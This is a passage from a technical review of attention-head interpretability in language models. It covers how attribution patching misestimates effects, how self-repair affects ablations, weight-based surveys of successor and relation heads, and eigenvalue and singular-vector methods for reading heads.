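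The approximation's accuracy also depends on the size of the change. In tests on GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it worked well for the outputs of individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch replaces everything at once.

### Three heads

In a hypothetical model with three heads of interest and σ = 1, head A has a tally score of 0.8 but gives the source token an attention weight of only 0.02 on this prompt. Its margin is 4, so its direct contribution is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 logits. Head B has a tally score of 0.4, an attention weight of 0.9 and a margin of 3, so it contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 logits. No later component responds to either head.

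Head C comes earlier in the model. Its tally score is 0 and it adds nothing directly to the logit difference, but its output helps head B attend to the source token. Without C, B's attention to that token falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Ablating C therefore lowers the logit difference by (0.9 − 0.2) × 3 = 2.1 logits, entirely through its indirect effect on B.

To find the gradient estimate for C, suppose that B's attention is a logistic function of its score q for the source token:

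α = 1 / (1 + e^(−q))

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the softmax takes this form when only one position's key changes. If we also assume that q depends linearly on C's output, the calculation has three steps.

1. An attention weight of 0.9 corresponds to q = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and a weight of 0.2 to q = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. Ablating C thus lowers the score by about 3.58.
2. The slope of the logistic function is α(1 − α), which at 0.9 is 0.09.
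3. Multiplying the slope, the change in score and B's margin gives 0.09 × 3.58 × 3 ≈ 0.97 logits.

| Head | Tally score | Direct contribution | Loss when ablated | Gradient estimate of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.97 |

The tally ranks A first and C last, while ablation ranks B first and A last. A's high tally score is still correct, because A would add 4 logits, more than B could, on a prompt where it attended fully to the source token. Removing B and C together causes a loss of 2.7 logits, less than the 4.8 from adding their separate losses, because all of C's effect passes through B.

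The estimate for C is less than half the true loss because B's attention is close to saturation. The logistic curve is almost flat near its maximum of 1, so the gradient there barely reflects the steep fall that follows a larger change. Computing the gradient in the run without C, where the slope is 0.16, would give an estimate of 1.72 instead. Estimates from the same pair of runs can therefore differ considerably depending on where the researcher computes the gradient.

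Low attention causes the same difficulty. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is about 3.9 for head A. If a change to the prompt raised A's attention from 0.02 to 0.5, A would add another 1.92 logits, but the gradient at 0.02 predicts an increase of only about 0.3.

The gradient can also overestimate an effect. If attention rises from 0.5, where the curve is steepest, to 0.9, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.55 instead of 0.4. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between components and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the actual effects.

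### Correcting the estimate

Kramár and colleagues reduce the saturation error by recomputing the softmax when they patch a head's queries or keys, the vectors that determine its attention scores. Only the steps after the softmax then rely on a gradient. If a patch to B's own query lowered B's attention to 0.2, this method would give the correct loss of 2.1. But the correction applies only to the head whose queries or keys are patched, so an estimate for C's output would still use a gradient through B's softmax.

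Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, which covers the whole network after the patched head. In the example, this raises the estimated loss by 1.39, to about 2.35, which is much closer to 2.1 but now slightly too high. Their reliability score is the absolute value of this term divided by that of the first-order estimate, and they recommend checking components that score above 0.3. Head C would score about 1.4.

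They give a real case that resembles head C. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small detects repeated names in the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied. It ranked 7th among heads by its actual effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32. The second-order correction raised it to 12th, which still understated its importance.

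Across 14 combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters, the average error of attribution patching on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Attribution patching can therefore be useful for a first search, but measuring the size of a particular head's effect still requires running the ablation.

### When later layers compensate

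The indirect effect can be negative. If later components make up for a missing head, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, and ablation makes the head look less important than it is in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as the direct effect minus the total effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

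Backup heads are one cause. Nanda describes how heads in later layers of GPT-2 Small increased their direct contributions to the answer after head 9 in layer 9 was zero-ablated. This differs from two heads performing the same function in parallel, where removing one still removes its contribution. A backup head may contribute little until the first head is removed, so a researcher who studies only the intact model could miss it.

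When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of the Chinchilla model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing head B would lower the logit by about 0.8 instead of 2.7. Part of the recovery came from later attention layers that increased their contributions. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token but lowered it less after the ablation.

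The 70% figure is for whole layers and can't be used to correct results for individual heads. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary training text and found that the repair for a given head varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Kamath and colleagues also suspected compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to change its answer to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention.

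Even with no backup heads, the final normalisation can hide part of a head's contribution. Ablation often makes the residual stream shorter, so σ falls to a smaller value σ′ and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct logit as

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the correct logit is 15, that the head contributed 0.5 and that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A change of 2% in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

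The same formula applies to a logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit itself. With a difference of 3, the rescaling adds only 0.06. Measuring a difference therefore removes much of this distortion, but it doesn't correct for backup heads.

### Predicted disagreements

Ameisen and Batson listed several reasons why a head with a high tally might not matter in practice, including a lack of attention, a weak output and indirect effects unrelated to succession. These reasons and the formulas above lead to four predictions for experiments on real heads.

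1. Some heads with high tallies will have almost no effect on a given task, because they don't attend to the source tokens there or because their margins are small. Direct logit attribution should also be low for these heads. In the first case, prompts that draw the head's attention to the source token should reveal its effect; in the second, they should change little.
2. Some heads with low tallies will have large effects because they supply information to later heads or MLPs. These should be more common in early and middle layers. Freezing the later components at their original outputs should remove most of the effect.
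3. Ablation will understate the importance of some heads with high tallies because backup heads or other later components compensate. Direct logit attribution should be high for such heads in the intact model, and removing the backup heads as well should cause a much larger loss.
4. Attribution patching will misjudge heads whose influence depends on large changes in attention. It should underestimate the effect when attention starts near 0 or 1 and moves far from it, and it can overestimate the effect when attention starts in between. Actual ablation of the same heads should expose the error.

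The tally should agree best with the other measures for late heads that attend strongly to the source token and have large margins and no backup. Comparing the measures only on such heads would be an easy test. Comparing them on early heads, or on prompts where the high-scoring heads hardly attend to the relevant tokens, would be a much harder one.

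## Surveys of heads by weights alone

A tally for one head takes so little computation that a researcher can run it on every head in several models. Gould and colleagues searched three families of models this way for a single relation, succession. Elhelo and Geva searched six models for 20 relations. Both surveys found far more matching heads than random orderings of the tokens would produce, although this is an easy standard to beat.

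### Successor heads in three model families

The search for successor heads grew out of work on GPT-2 Small. In *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues examined how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and found that two heads could account for most of its performance. Their findings extended to months and numbers, so the heads were probably doing something more general than recalling the order of the days of the week.

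Gould and colleagues then scored heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families on the eight ordered sequences described above. They found heads over the 50% cut-off in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Different organisations trained these families on different data, so such heads seem to form repeatedly in training. This is plausible, since incrementing often helps a model predict dates, numbered lists and page numbers. However, some of these heads may increment only numerals, which is enough to pass the cut-off.

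### How one head increments both numbers and months

The head Gould and colleagues studied most closely is L12H0, head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B. They argue that it maps "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "4" to "5" using a representation of position that numerals share with several kinds of words, rather than a separate mapping for each pair.

Part of the evidence comes from the sparse autoencoder and the linear classifier described earlier. Gould and colleagues call the autoencoder's last-digit features "mod 10" features, because the last digit is the remainder after division by ten. They found neurons in the first MLP with the same period of ten along the numerals. They also changed the head's behaviour by adding and subtracting mod-10 features in a token's vector. This intervention is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier can detect information that the head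 doesn't use.

Linearity explains how one matrix can handle both "2" and "February". Suppose that the vector for "February" is the sum of a feature for the digit 2 and a feature for months. W_OV and U are linear, so the row for "February" is the sum of what each feature would produce alone. In made-up numbers:

| Output token | From the digit feature | From the month feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
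| March | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| third | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| April | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only "March" benefits from both features. Replacing the month feature with one for numerals would rank "3" first, with "March" and "third" below it. This matches the earlier ranking, where "two", "second" and "February" followed "2".

The last digit can't be the whole explanation. December is the twelfth month, so it has the same last digit as February, and a head with only the two features in the table would continue both with "March". The numbers 13 and 23 also differ only in their tens digit. The head needs other information to distinguish these cases, and something else altogether for days and letters, where the mod-10 features did not work.

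Later work supports the role of base ten. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found, through probing and interventions, that language models represent each digit of a number separately, with the ten possible values arranged in a circle. Levy and Geva started from the observation that models' errors on numerical tasks are often spread across the answer's digits instead of clustering around its value.

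A circular arrangement of digits would suit a head that increments them. If the digit d lies at an angle of 36d degrees, a fixed matrix can add one by rotating the vector 36 degrees, and 9 leads back to 0 without a special rule. If each output digit's logit depends on how closely the rotated vector points towards that digit, the correct successor scores 1, and the digits on either side of it, one of which is the input digit, score cos 36°, or about 0.81. The head would have a perfect top-1 tally for single digits, but it would raise the input digit's logit almost as much as the successor's.

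Carrying is harder to explain with separate digits. The tens digit has to change between 19 and 20 but stay the same between 18 and 19, so no fixed rotation of the tens digit works for both. A head could solve this by using another property of the token, such as a feature specific to "19". It would be hard to tell from a tally whether it did, because only about one numeral in ten requires a carry, and a head that failed on all of them could still get 90% right.

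### Successor heads during training

Both surveys describe fully trained models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed heads during training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), using Pythia models, which have 154 saved checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens. They identified the components that mattered for tasks such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They then measured how strongly the heads among those components behaved like successor heads at each checkpoint.

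Successor heads appeared after a similar number of tokens in models of different sizes, around the time the models learned to complete the years correctly. The heads' successor behaviour later weakened, but the models' performance on the task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been incrementing by then, each with more influence on the logits. A tally could detect the drop in the number of heads but not their greater influence, because it ignores the size of the entries in M.

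In Pythia-160m, the main successor head also changed during training. Head 9 in layer 5 lost the behaviour towards the end, just as head 0 in layer 11 gained it. A list of successor heads is therefore valid only for the checkpoint it was made from, and researchers would have to repeat the tally after further training.

### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva extended the search to four categories of relation: algorithmic (such as copying, or mapping a word to its first letter), knowledge, linguistic and translation. They studied Pythia, Llama-3.1, GPT-2 xl and Phi-2, a Microsoft model from 2023 with 2.7 billion parameters. For each of ten of the relations, the table gives the number of heads in each model that reached the 15% cut-off Elhelo and Geva used. The bottom row gives each model's total number of heads.

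| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Phi-2 | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 71 | 27 | 23 | 25 | 3 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 26 | 31 | 17 | 5 | 26 |
| Year to following year | 47 | 14 | 22 | 16 | – | – |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 27 | 28 | 47 | 8 | 25 |
| Copying | 35 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Word to antonym | 12 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
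| Word to synonym | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Word to first letter | 4 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| Word to last letter | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All heads in the model | 1,200 | 1,024 | 1,440 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

The number of heads varies more between relations than the sizes of the word lists can explain. Almost no heads link homophones, such as "steal" and "steel", although the list has 88 to 103 pairs, two to three times as many as the list of capitals. Predicting a word's homophone right after it would rarely help a model. Many more heads link words to their first letters than to their last, perhaps because acronyms require first letters and few texts require last letters.

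Llama-3.1 70B has 26 heads for capitals, or 0.5% of all its heads, while Pythia 12B has 31, or 2.2%. In GPT-2 xl the share is 5%. These figures can't tell us whether newer models use fewer heads for such relations, because the models also differ in tokeniser, word list, k and input vector. Llama-3.1 8B and 70B have almost the same share of capital heads, even though Elhelo and Geva used the first MLP's output for one and raw embeddings for the other.

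Copying falls even more steeply, from 35 heads in GPT-2 xl to one in Llama-3.1 70B. Elhelo and Geva used a larger k for Llama-3.1 to allow for its larger vocabulary, which could otherwise lower the count because a copying head might favour another spelling of the word. In the earlier example of "water", a head that ranked all the variants first, but in random order, would succeed about equally often in Llama-3.1 (3/13) and GPT-2 (1/5). Name copying, by contrast, remained common in the larger Llama model.

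The counts do not show how high the best head scored on each relation. In Pythia 12B, one head reached 100% for following years and another reached 97% for capitals (31 of 32 countries). In Llama-3.1 70B, the best scores were 95% for first letters and 87% for capitals, but only 16% for homophones. The result for years is less impressive than a perfect score in the survey of successor heads, because a hit requires only that the next year be among the ten highest tokens. A head that raised several nearby years, including the year it attended to, could score a hit without incrementing anything.

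Elhelo and Geva conclude from the distributions for several relations that different models encode relations in their heads to similar degrees, but the agreement is loose. For comparatives, the best head scored 95% in Pythia 12B and 57% in Llama-3.1 70B. For capitals, the best head in Llama-3.1 8B scored only 49%.

They also found that the scores for a relation cover a wide range within each model, rather than splitting into a few high-scoring heads and many near zero, so the counts depend on the cut-off. Llama-3.1 8B has no relation heads for "object to superclass", the relation between words such as "tiger" and "animal". Its best head scored 15% after rounding, or nine hits out of 62 pairs (14.5%), and one more hit would have made it a relation head.

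Researchers can check these surveys against heads whose functions are already known. Elhelo and Geva recovered all the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 Small as copying or suppressing names, as well as heads for copying and for capitals that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Medium. They also found 25 more heads of these kinds in GPT-2 Small and 46 in GPT-2 Medium. These additional heads may be active in tasks that nobody had examined, as Elhelo and Geva suggest, but some may never attend to the relevant words, and researchers can't tell which from the weights alone.

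### Heads with several relations, and where they lie

Many heads passed the cut-off for more than one relation. The share of relation heads that covered more than one of the four categories was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models. Elhelo and Geva describe this as a decline with model size, with Llama-3.1 8B as an exception. But the share does not change between the two Pythia models or between Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, so the decline could come from differences in architecture, training data or tokeniser instead.

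A head with several relations may still perform only one operation. Copying heads also tend to raise tokens similar to the one they copy. When such a head in GPT-2 xl attends to "big", variants of "big" might fill half of its top ten tokens, and the other half could include "bigger" and "large". The head could then pass the tests for copying, comparatives and synonyms with a single operation, and would count as both algorithmic and linguistic. Comparing the comparative scores of heads with similar copying scores would show how often this happens.

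Between 20% and 36% of the relation heads suppressed the expected output of at least one relation. GPT-2 xl has 19 heads that lower the score of a country's capital, and Phi-2 has 29 that lower the score of an adjective's comparative form. Heads therefore suppress much more than the copied words in McDougall and colleagues' study, although the tally can't show when lowering the score of a correct answer would help a model.

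In all the models, most relation heads lie in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features that later layers use but the output vocabulary can't express. Early heads can also act through many later layers, and M leaves out these indirect effects, so a low count in the early layers doesn't mean that few heads there have a function.

### Heads that share value weights

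Grouped-query attention complicates the counts for Llama-3.1. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own query, key, value and output weights. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of key and value weights, which saves memory when the model generates text. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads and eight sets of key and value weights per layer, so four heads share each set. In Llama-3.1 70B, eight heads share each set.

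For head h in group g, the matrix becomes

W_OV(h) = W_V(g) · W_O(h)

Every head in the group first reduces the residual-stream vector with the same matrix, W_V(g), so all the heads can use whatever information about the country it preserves. If W_V(g) maps "France" and "Spain" to the same short vector, no head in the group can map them to different capitals.

Heads in a group share value weights, but each has its own output matrix, so one head could map countries to capitals while its neighbour mapped them to languages. A head whose output matrix had the opposite sign to its neighbour's would suppress whatever the neighbour promoted. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in a group often have the same relations or suppressive variants of them. Shared value weights make this easier but do not force it, so training must also have made the output matrices similar, or similar with the sign reversed.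 Each head also has its own query weights, so heads in a group can attend to the same word in different circumstances.

Heads in the same group are not independent discoveries. The 26 capital heads in Llama-3.1 70B could come from as few as four groups, and the five in Llama-3.1 8B from as few as two. Counting groups as well as heads would make these models easier to compare with GPT-2 and Pythia.

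### Whether random matrices are a strict enough control

Only five of the random matrices described earlier, all in GPT-2 xl, passed the 15% cut-off, so sampling noise alone can't explain the trained heads. But random matrices are a poor test of whether the scores merely reflect similar embeddings, which is the question Elhelo and Geva wanted to answer with them.

A matrix with independent Gaussian entries sends every input vector in a random direction. The embeddings of "big" and "bigger" may be almost identical, but multiplying the vector for "big" by the matrix gives a result with no particular relation to "bigger". The matrix therefore scores near chance whether or not such similarity inflates the scores of real heads. Random matrices can still pass by luck because similar inputs produce similar outputs. If the vectors for countries all end up pointing towards words for cities, many capitals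 count as hits at once. This may be how the five matrices in GPT-2 xl passed.

A more direct test would leave the similarity between embeddings intact. In GPT-2 xl, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a researcher could replace W_OV with a projection onto 64 random directions. The projection acts like a generic copying head, raising tokens whose embeddings resemble the input's. If it scored 20% for comparatives, a trained head could reach the same score without a special mechanism for them. In models with separate matrices, a trained copying head could provide the baseline.

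The random matrices also have the wrong structure. A vector in GPT-2 xl has 1,600 coordinates and each head has a width of 64, so W_OV has rank at most 64, while a Gaussian matrix of the same size has rank 1,600. The singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along each direction. In a Gaussian matrix they are spread in a predictable way, but in a trained head a few large ones may account for most of the total.

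Matching the rank and singular values would make the control more realistic, but probably not much stricter. If the output directions are random, each row of M still favours random tokens, and the average score stays near chance. Concentrating the strength in a few directions would mainly make the rows more alike, so a matrix that got hits by chance would get more of them at once. A stricter control has to keep the directions that the trained head uses.

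The singular value decomposition allows this. It writes the head's matrix as

W_OV = A S Bᵀ

where the columns of A are the directions that the head reads, the columns of B are the directions that it writes, and S contains the singular values. Inserting a random rotation Q gives

W′ = A S Q Bᵀ

The scrambled matrix has the same rank and singular values and reads from and writes to the same subspaces, but it connects inputs to outputs at random. If a trained head scored no better than its scrambled versions, its score would come from the subspaces it uses and not from a mapping between particular words. Shuffling the targets, as suggested earlier, would still be needed to detect a head that promotes the same capitals for every country, because scrambling would lower that head's score too.

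GPT-2 xl has 1,200 heads, and Elhelo and Geva tested each for 18 relations in a promoting and a suppressing version, which makes 43,200 scores. If a score counted whenever it beat 99.9% of the scrambled versions, about 43 would pass by chance. That is few compared with the counts for capitals and name copying, but chance could explain the relations with only one or two heads.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

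A limited search in October 2026 found no token tallies for models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest models in the two surveys are the Llama-3.1 models, from 2024. The same method would work on many recent open-weight models, but outsiders can't apply it to closed models because it requires access to the weights.

Recent weight-based work has mostly compared heads with each other. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures how much the subspace a head writes to overlaps with those that later heads read from. In GPT-2 Small, this measure recovered some connections that Wang and colleagues had found by intervening on the running model, such as one between a head that makes later heads avoid one name and a head that copies the other name. The comparison with later heads' value weights was harder to interpret. *Interpreting Language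 Model Parameters* (2026) compares the OV subspaces of heads that attend to the previous token and reports weak evidence that they read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. Neither measure shows which output token a head would promote for a given input token.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) returns to succession but searches for successor heads by their attention patterns, assuming that such a head attends to the most recent item and increments it. It tests Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, all released by 2024, on sequences of five days, months, ordinals or numbers. The models gave the correct next item in 76% to 81% of cases. In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidate heads put at least 78% of their attention on the most recent item. In Pythia 1B, the leading candidate, head 5 in layer 3, put only 7% on that item and 91% on the one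 before it.

If this head had the OV circuit of a successor head, it would produce the wrong answer. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", it would attend mainly to "Tuesday" and promote "Wednesday" rather than "Thursday". A tally of its weights could test this directly. A high successor score would suggest that the head works against the correct answer on these prompts, while a high score for the item two steps ahead would mean that it skips from "Tuesday" to "Thursday". If both scores were low, the head chosen for its attention pattern would probably have some other function.

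## Reading the same weights without a hypothesis chosen in advance

A tally can only detect a function that someone has thought to test. Elhelo and Geva scored every head for 20 relations, but none was "period of time to the next longer period", so those scores could not have revealed the head in Pythia 6.9B that maps "month" to "year". To be tested this way, a function must also be expressible as pairs of single tokens, which rules out idioms and anything that depends on a token's position.

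Several methods search M or W_OV for structure without a relation chosen in advance. Their results are harder to check than a tally, because there is no list of expected answers to compare them with.

### Eigenvalues and the copying score

The count of copying heads in a one-layer model, mentioned earlier, relied on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a mixture of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is that multiple. If v holds one weight per token, then

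v M = λ v

When λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the tokens in it, and when λ is negative, it lowers them. Elhage and colleagues combined the eigenvalues into one number:

copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Some eigenvalues are complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The calculation takes little compute even though M is huge, because M = E W_V W_O U has the same non-zero eigenvalues as W_O U E W_V, which is only a 64-by-64 matrix for a head of width 64.

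The numerator equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, which is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits. A high score therefore indicates copying on average, but individual tokens can be exceptions. Suppose that attending to token A adds 4 to A's logit and subtracts 3 from B's, while attending to B adds 2 to A's logit and subtracts 1 from B's. If we ignore all other tokens, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But the head promotes A whichever token it attends to, so its copy tally is 1/2.

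The score can also change while the predictions stay the same. With 50,000 tokens, adding 0.001 to every entry of M raises the sum of the eigenvalues by 50 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting each row's average before computing the score prevents this.

Heads with different functions can also have the same score. The next table shows four hypothetical heads acting on a pair of opposites, "hot" and "cold", with all other entries of M set to zero. Each head treats the two words alike, so its eigenvectors are their sum and difference.

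| What the head promotes | Change to the word's own logit | Change to its opposite's logit | Eigenvalue of hot + cold | Eigenvalue of hot − cold | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The opposite | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The opposite, while suppressing the word | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

A head that promotes both words gets the same score as one that copies. A perfect successor head for the days of the week would score 0, because its seven eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a circle and add up to zero. A head with no recognisable function could also score 0.

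The individual eigenvalues contain more information than the score. In the experiment with 54 pairs of opposites, the author also plotted the eigenvalues of the OV matrix for the best antonym head in each of 13 models. The largest eigenvalues almost always had a negative real part and almost no imaginary part. A random sample of heads did not show this pattern, and neither did a head in Pythia-1b that promoted both words of a pair.

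The last row of the table suggests an explanation. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, so an antonym head needs to reverse only the difference between them. The negative eigenvalues could belong to the directions that the head reverses. The author tried to isolate and manipulate these directions, but the results were inconclusive. This may be because the head also converts vectors from the form in which it receives tokens to the form that U reads, while an eigenvector of W_OV compares the head's input and output as if both had the same form.

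Antonym heads have large negative eigenvalues, but nobody has shown that these eigenvalues produce the antonyms. Nor are they enough to identify an antonym head, because a head that only suppressed the attended word would have them too.

### The largest entries of M

A more direct approach is to sort the entries of M and read the token pairs at the top. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2023) did this in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. Elhelo and Geva point out two drawbacks, and both follow from the formula for a single entry:

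M[s, t] = e_s W_OV u_t

If one token's embedding e_s points in the same direction as another's but is three times as long, all the entries in its row are three times as large. Ranking pairs by the size of their entries will then favour that token's pairs, although the head treats both tokens alike. When the model runs, layer normalisation would remove most of this difference before the head read the vector. A tally avoids the problem because it only compares entries within a row.

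The length of u_t affects the columns similarly, but this is less of an artefact. The model computes its real logits with the same vectors, so a token with a longer u_t does receive larger changes.

The other drawback is that the largest entries can come from very few rows. Each row contains about 50,000 entries, so a single token whose embedding has a large norm could supply the whole list of largest entries. The list would then describe the head's behaviour on that token alone.

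### The tokens that a head changes most

Elhelo and Geva instead select the input tokens first and then read the largest entries in each token's row. To select them, they measure how much the head stretches a token's vector:

σ_t = ‖e_t W_OV‖ / ‖e_t‖

Dividing by the original length removes the advantage of long embeddings. The method then selects the 30 tokens with the largest ratios, lists the five highest outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to describe any pattern or answer "Unclear". The pairs chosen this way differ greatly from the largest entries of M. In GPT-2 xl, their average overlap was only 0.01, measured as shared pairs divided by distinct pairs across the two lists. Two lists of 150 pairs with this overlap would have about three in common.

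The head that extends periods of time is head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B. Its highest outputs include "months" for "weeks", "year" for "month" and "decade" for "years". Head 3 in layer 15 of the same model links historical names to years. Its top output is 1943 for "Roosevelt" and 1863 for "Confederate". A researcher might not have thought to test either relation. The second would also be awkward to tally, because several years are reasonable answers for each name.

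GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva examined 107 of the heads with patterns more closely. Of these, 38% had semantic functions, such as extending periods of time, 36% had algorithmic functions, such as capitalising a word, and 26% had linguistic functions, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition".

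Five graduate students checked the descriptions for a random sample of 272 heads. For 80% of them, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its errors, or about 17% of the sample, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is typical, more than a quarter of the descriptions are of patterns that people can't see, and the share of heads with a visible pattern is closer to 47% than to 62%. GPT-4o described a pattern for 95% of the heads that had a visible one, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

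The students had to find a pattern in at least 20 of the 30 rows, but they could also accept lists whose outputs were related only to each other, such as numbers in every row. A head that promoted numbers after any token would qualify, even though it doesn't map particular inputs to particular outputs. A tally has the same weakness if a head can score by promoting ten capitals after every country, but here the researcher can't shuffle the targets to check for it because there are none.

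The method also uses very little of M. Thirty tokens are about 0.06% of a vocabulary of 50,000, and the five highest outputs don't show what a head suppresses. Like a tally, σ_t doesn't show whether the head ever attends to the token, and parts of a long output vector may have little effect on the logits. The descriptions are best treated as hypotheses. To test the one about historical names, a researcher could collect names not among the 30 and count how often a year from the person's lifetime appears in the top ten outputs.

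The same quantities can describe a head without a language model to interpret them. Elhelo and Geva calculated how unevenly σ_t is distributed over the vocabulary and how many different tokens are the top output in at least one row of M. The distribution was most uneven in early layers, where heads acted strongly on a narrow set of inputs. The number of different top outputs generally fell towards the later layers, with a slight rise at the end. They suggest that later heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs. A head that maps every word to its first letter would be an extreme case.

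### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition from the last section, W_OV = A S Bᵀ, splits a head into channels, each with a reading direction a_i, a writing direction b_i and a strength s_i. In these terms,

σ_t = √(Σ_i s_i² cos²θ_i)

where θ_i is the angle between the token's vector and a_i. The tokens that a head stretches most are therefore those whose vectors lie close to its strongest reading directions.

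Researchers can also interpret the directions themselves. Millidge and Black (2022), in *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*, projected singular vectors onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting token lists. Elhelo and Geva object that this approach ignores which inputs lead to which outputs. Suppose a head has one channel that writes towards capitals and another that writes towards languages. If countries activate the first and famous people the second, the head maps countries to capitals. Swapping the two reading directions would make the head map countries to languages instead, but the lists of output tokens would stay the same.

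Reading a_i and b_i together solves this problem, but others remain:

- Reversing the signs of both a_i and b_i leaves W_OV unchanged. Whether the head promotes the tokens at the top or the bottom of a list depends on the input.
- If two channels are equally strong, the decomposition isn't unique. A head that maps three countries to their capitals with equal strength could have channels that each mix all three.
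- The reading directions are always perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. The features that a model uses may not be. Independent component analysis, which researchers have tried on successor heads, drops this requirement.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to both circuits. Each QK channel matches a direction at the attending position with a direction at the attended one, and the OV channels determine what moves between them. For every head in Llama 3.2-1B, they took the three strongest attending, attended and value-reading directions. They had a language model describe the passages in which Llama's internal vectors aligned with each direction, and scored how well the description predicted other such passages.

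In head 25 of layer 11, one attending direction was described as concerning religious and cultural festivals, and the matching attended direction as concerning months, holidays and seasonal events. The strongest value-reading direction concerned Christmas, and the next strongest concerned Halloween. In an example text, the head attended from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", which Cho and colleagues interpret as turning an ordinary pumpkin into a Halloween pumpkin. This attention weakened when they set the strength of the matching QK channel to zero. The head also had directions related to places, so the label "Halloween head" would cover only part of its behaviour.

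The intervention confirms the interpretation of the QK channel, at least in this example, but it doesn't show what the head writes. Cho and colleagues described the directions that the OV circuit reads but not the ones it writes, which Millidge and Black's approach covers. Cho and colleagues also had to run the model on text to produce their descriptions, though the decomposition itself doesn't require this.

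The descriptions predicted the passages for these directions with scores between 0.93 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. Cho and colleagues warn against treating such scores as evidence that a direction matters, because the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random features. Many other singular vectors scored zero, possibly because they represent something too abstract for a description of the text or because one direction combines several features.

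In a comparison of 800 words, those with larger effects on the model's answers to a set of questions, such as famous names, tended to have longer projections onto the strongest attended and value-reading directions. This may partly explain why specific words such as "Roosevelt" are among the tokens that heads stretch most.

### Comparing heads by the subspaces they use

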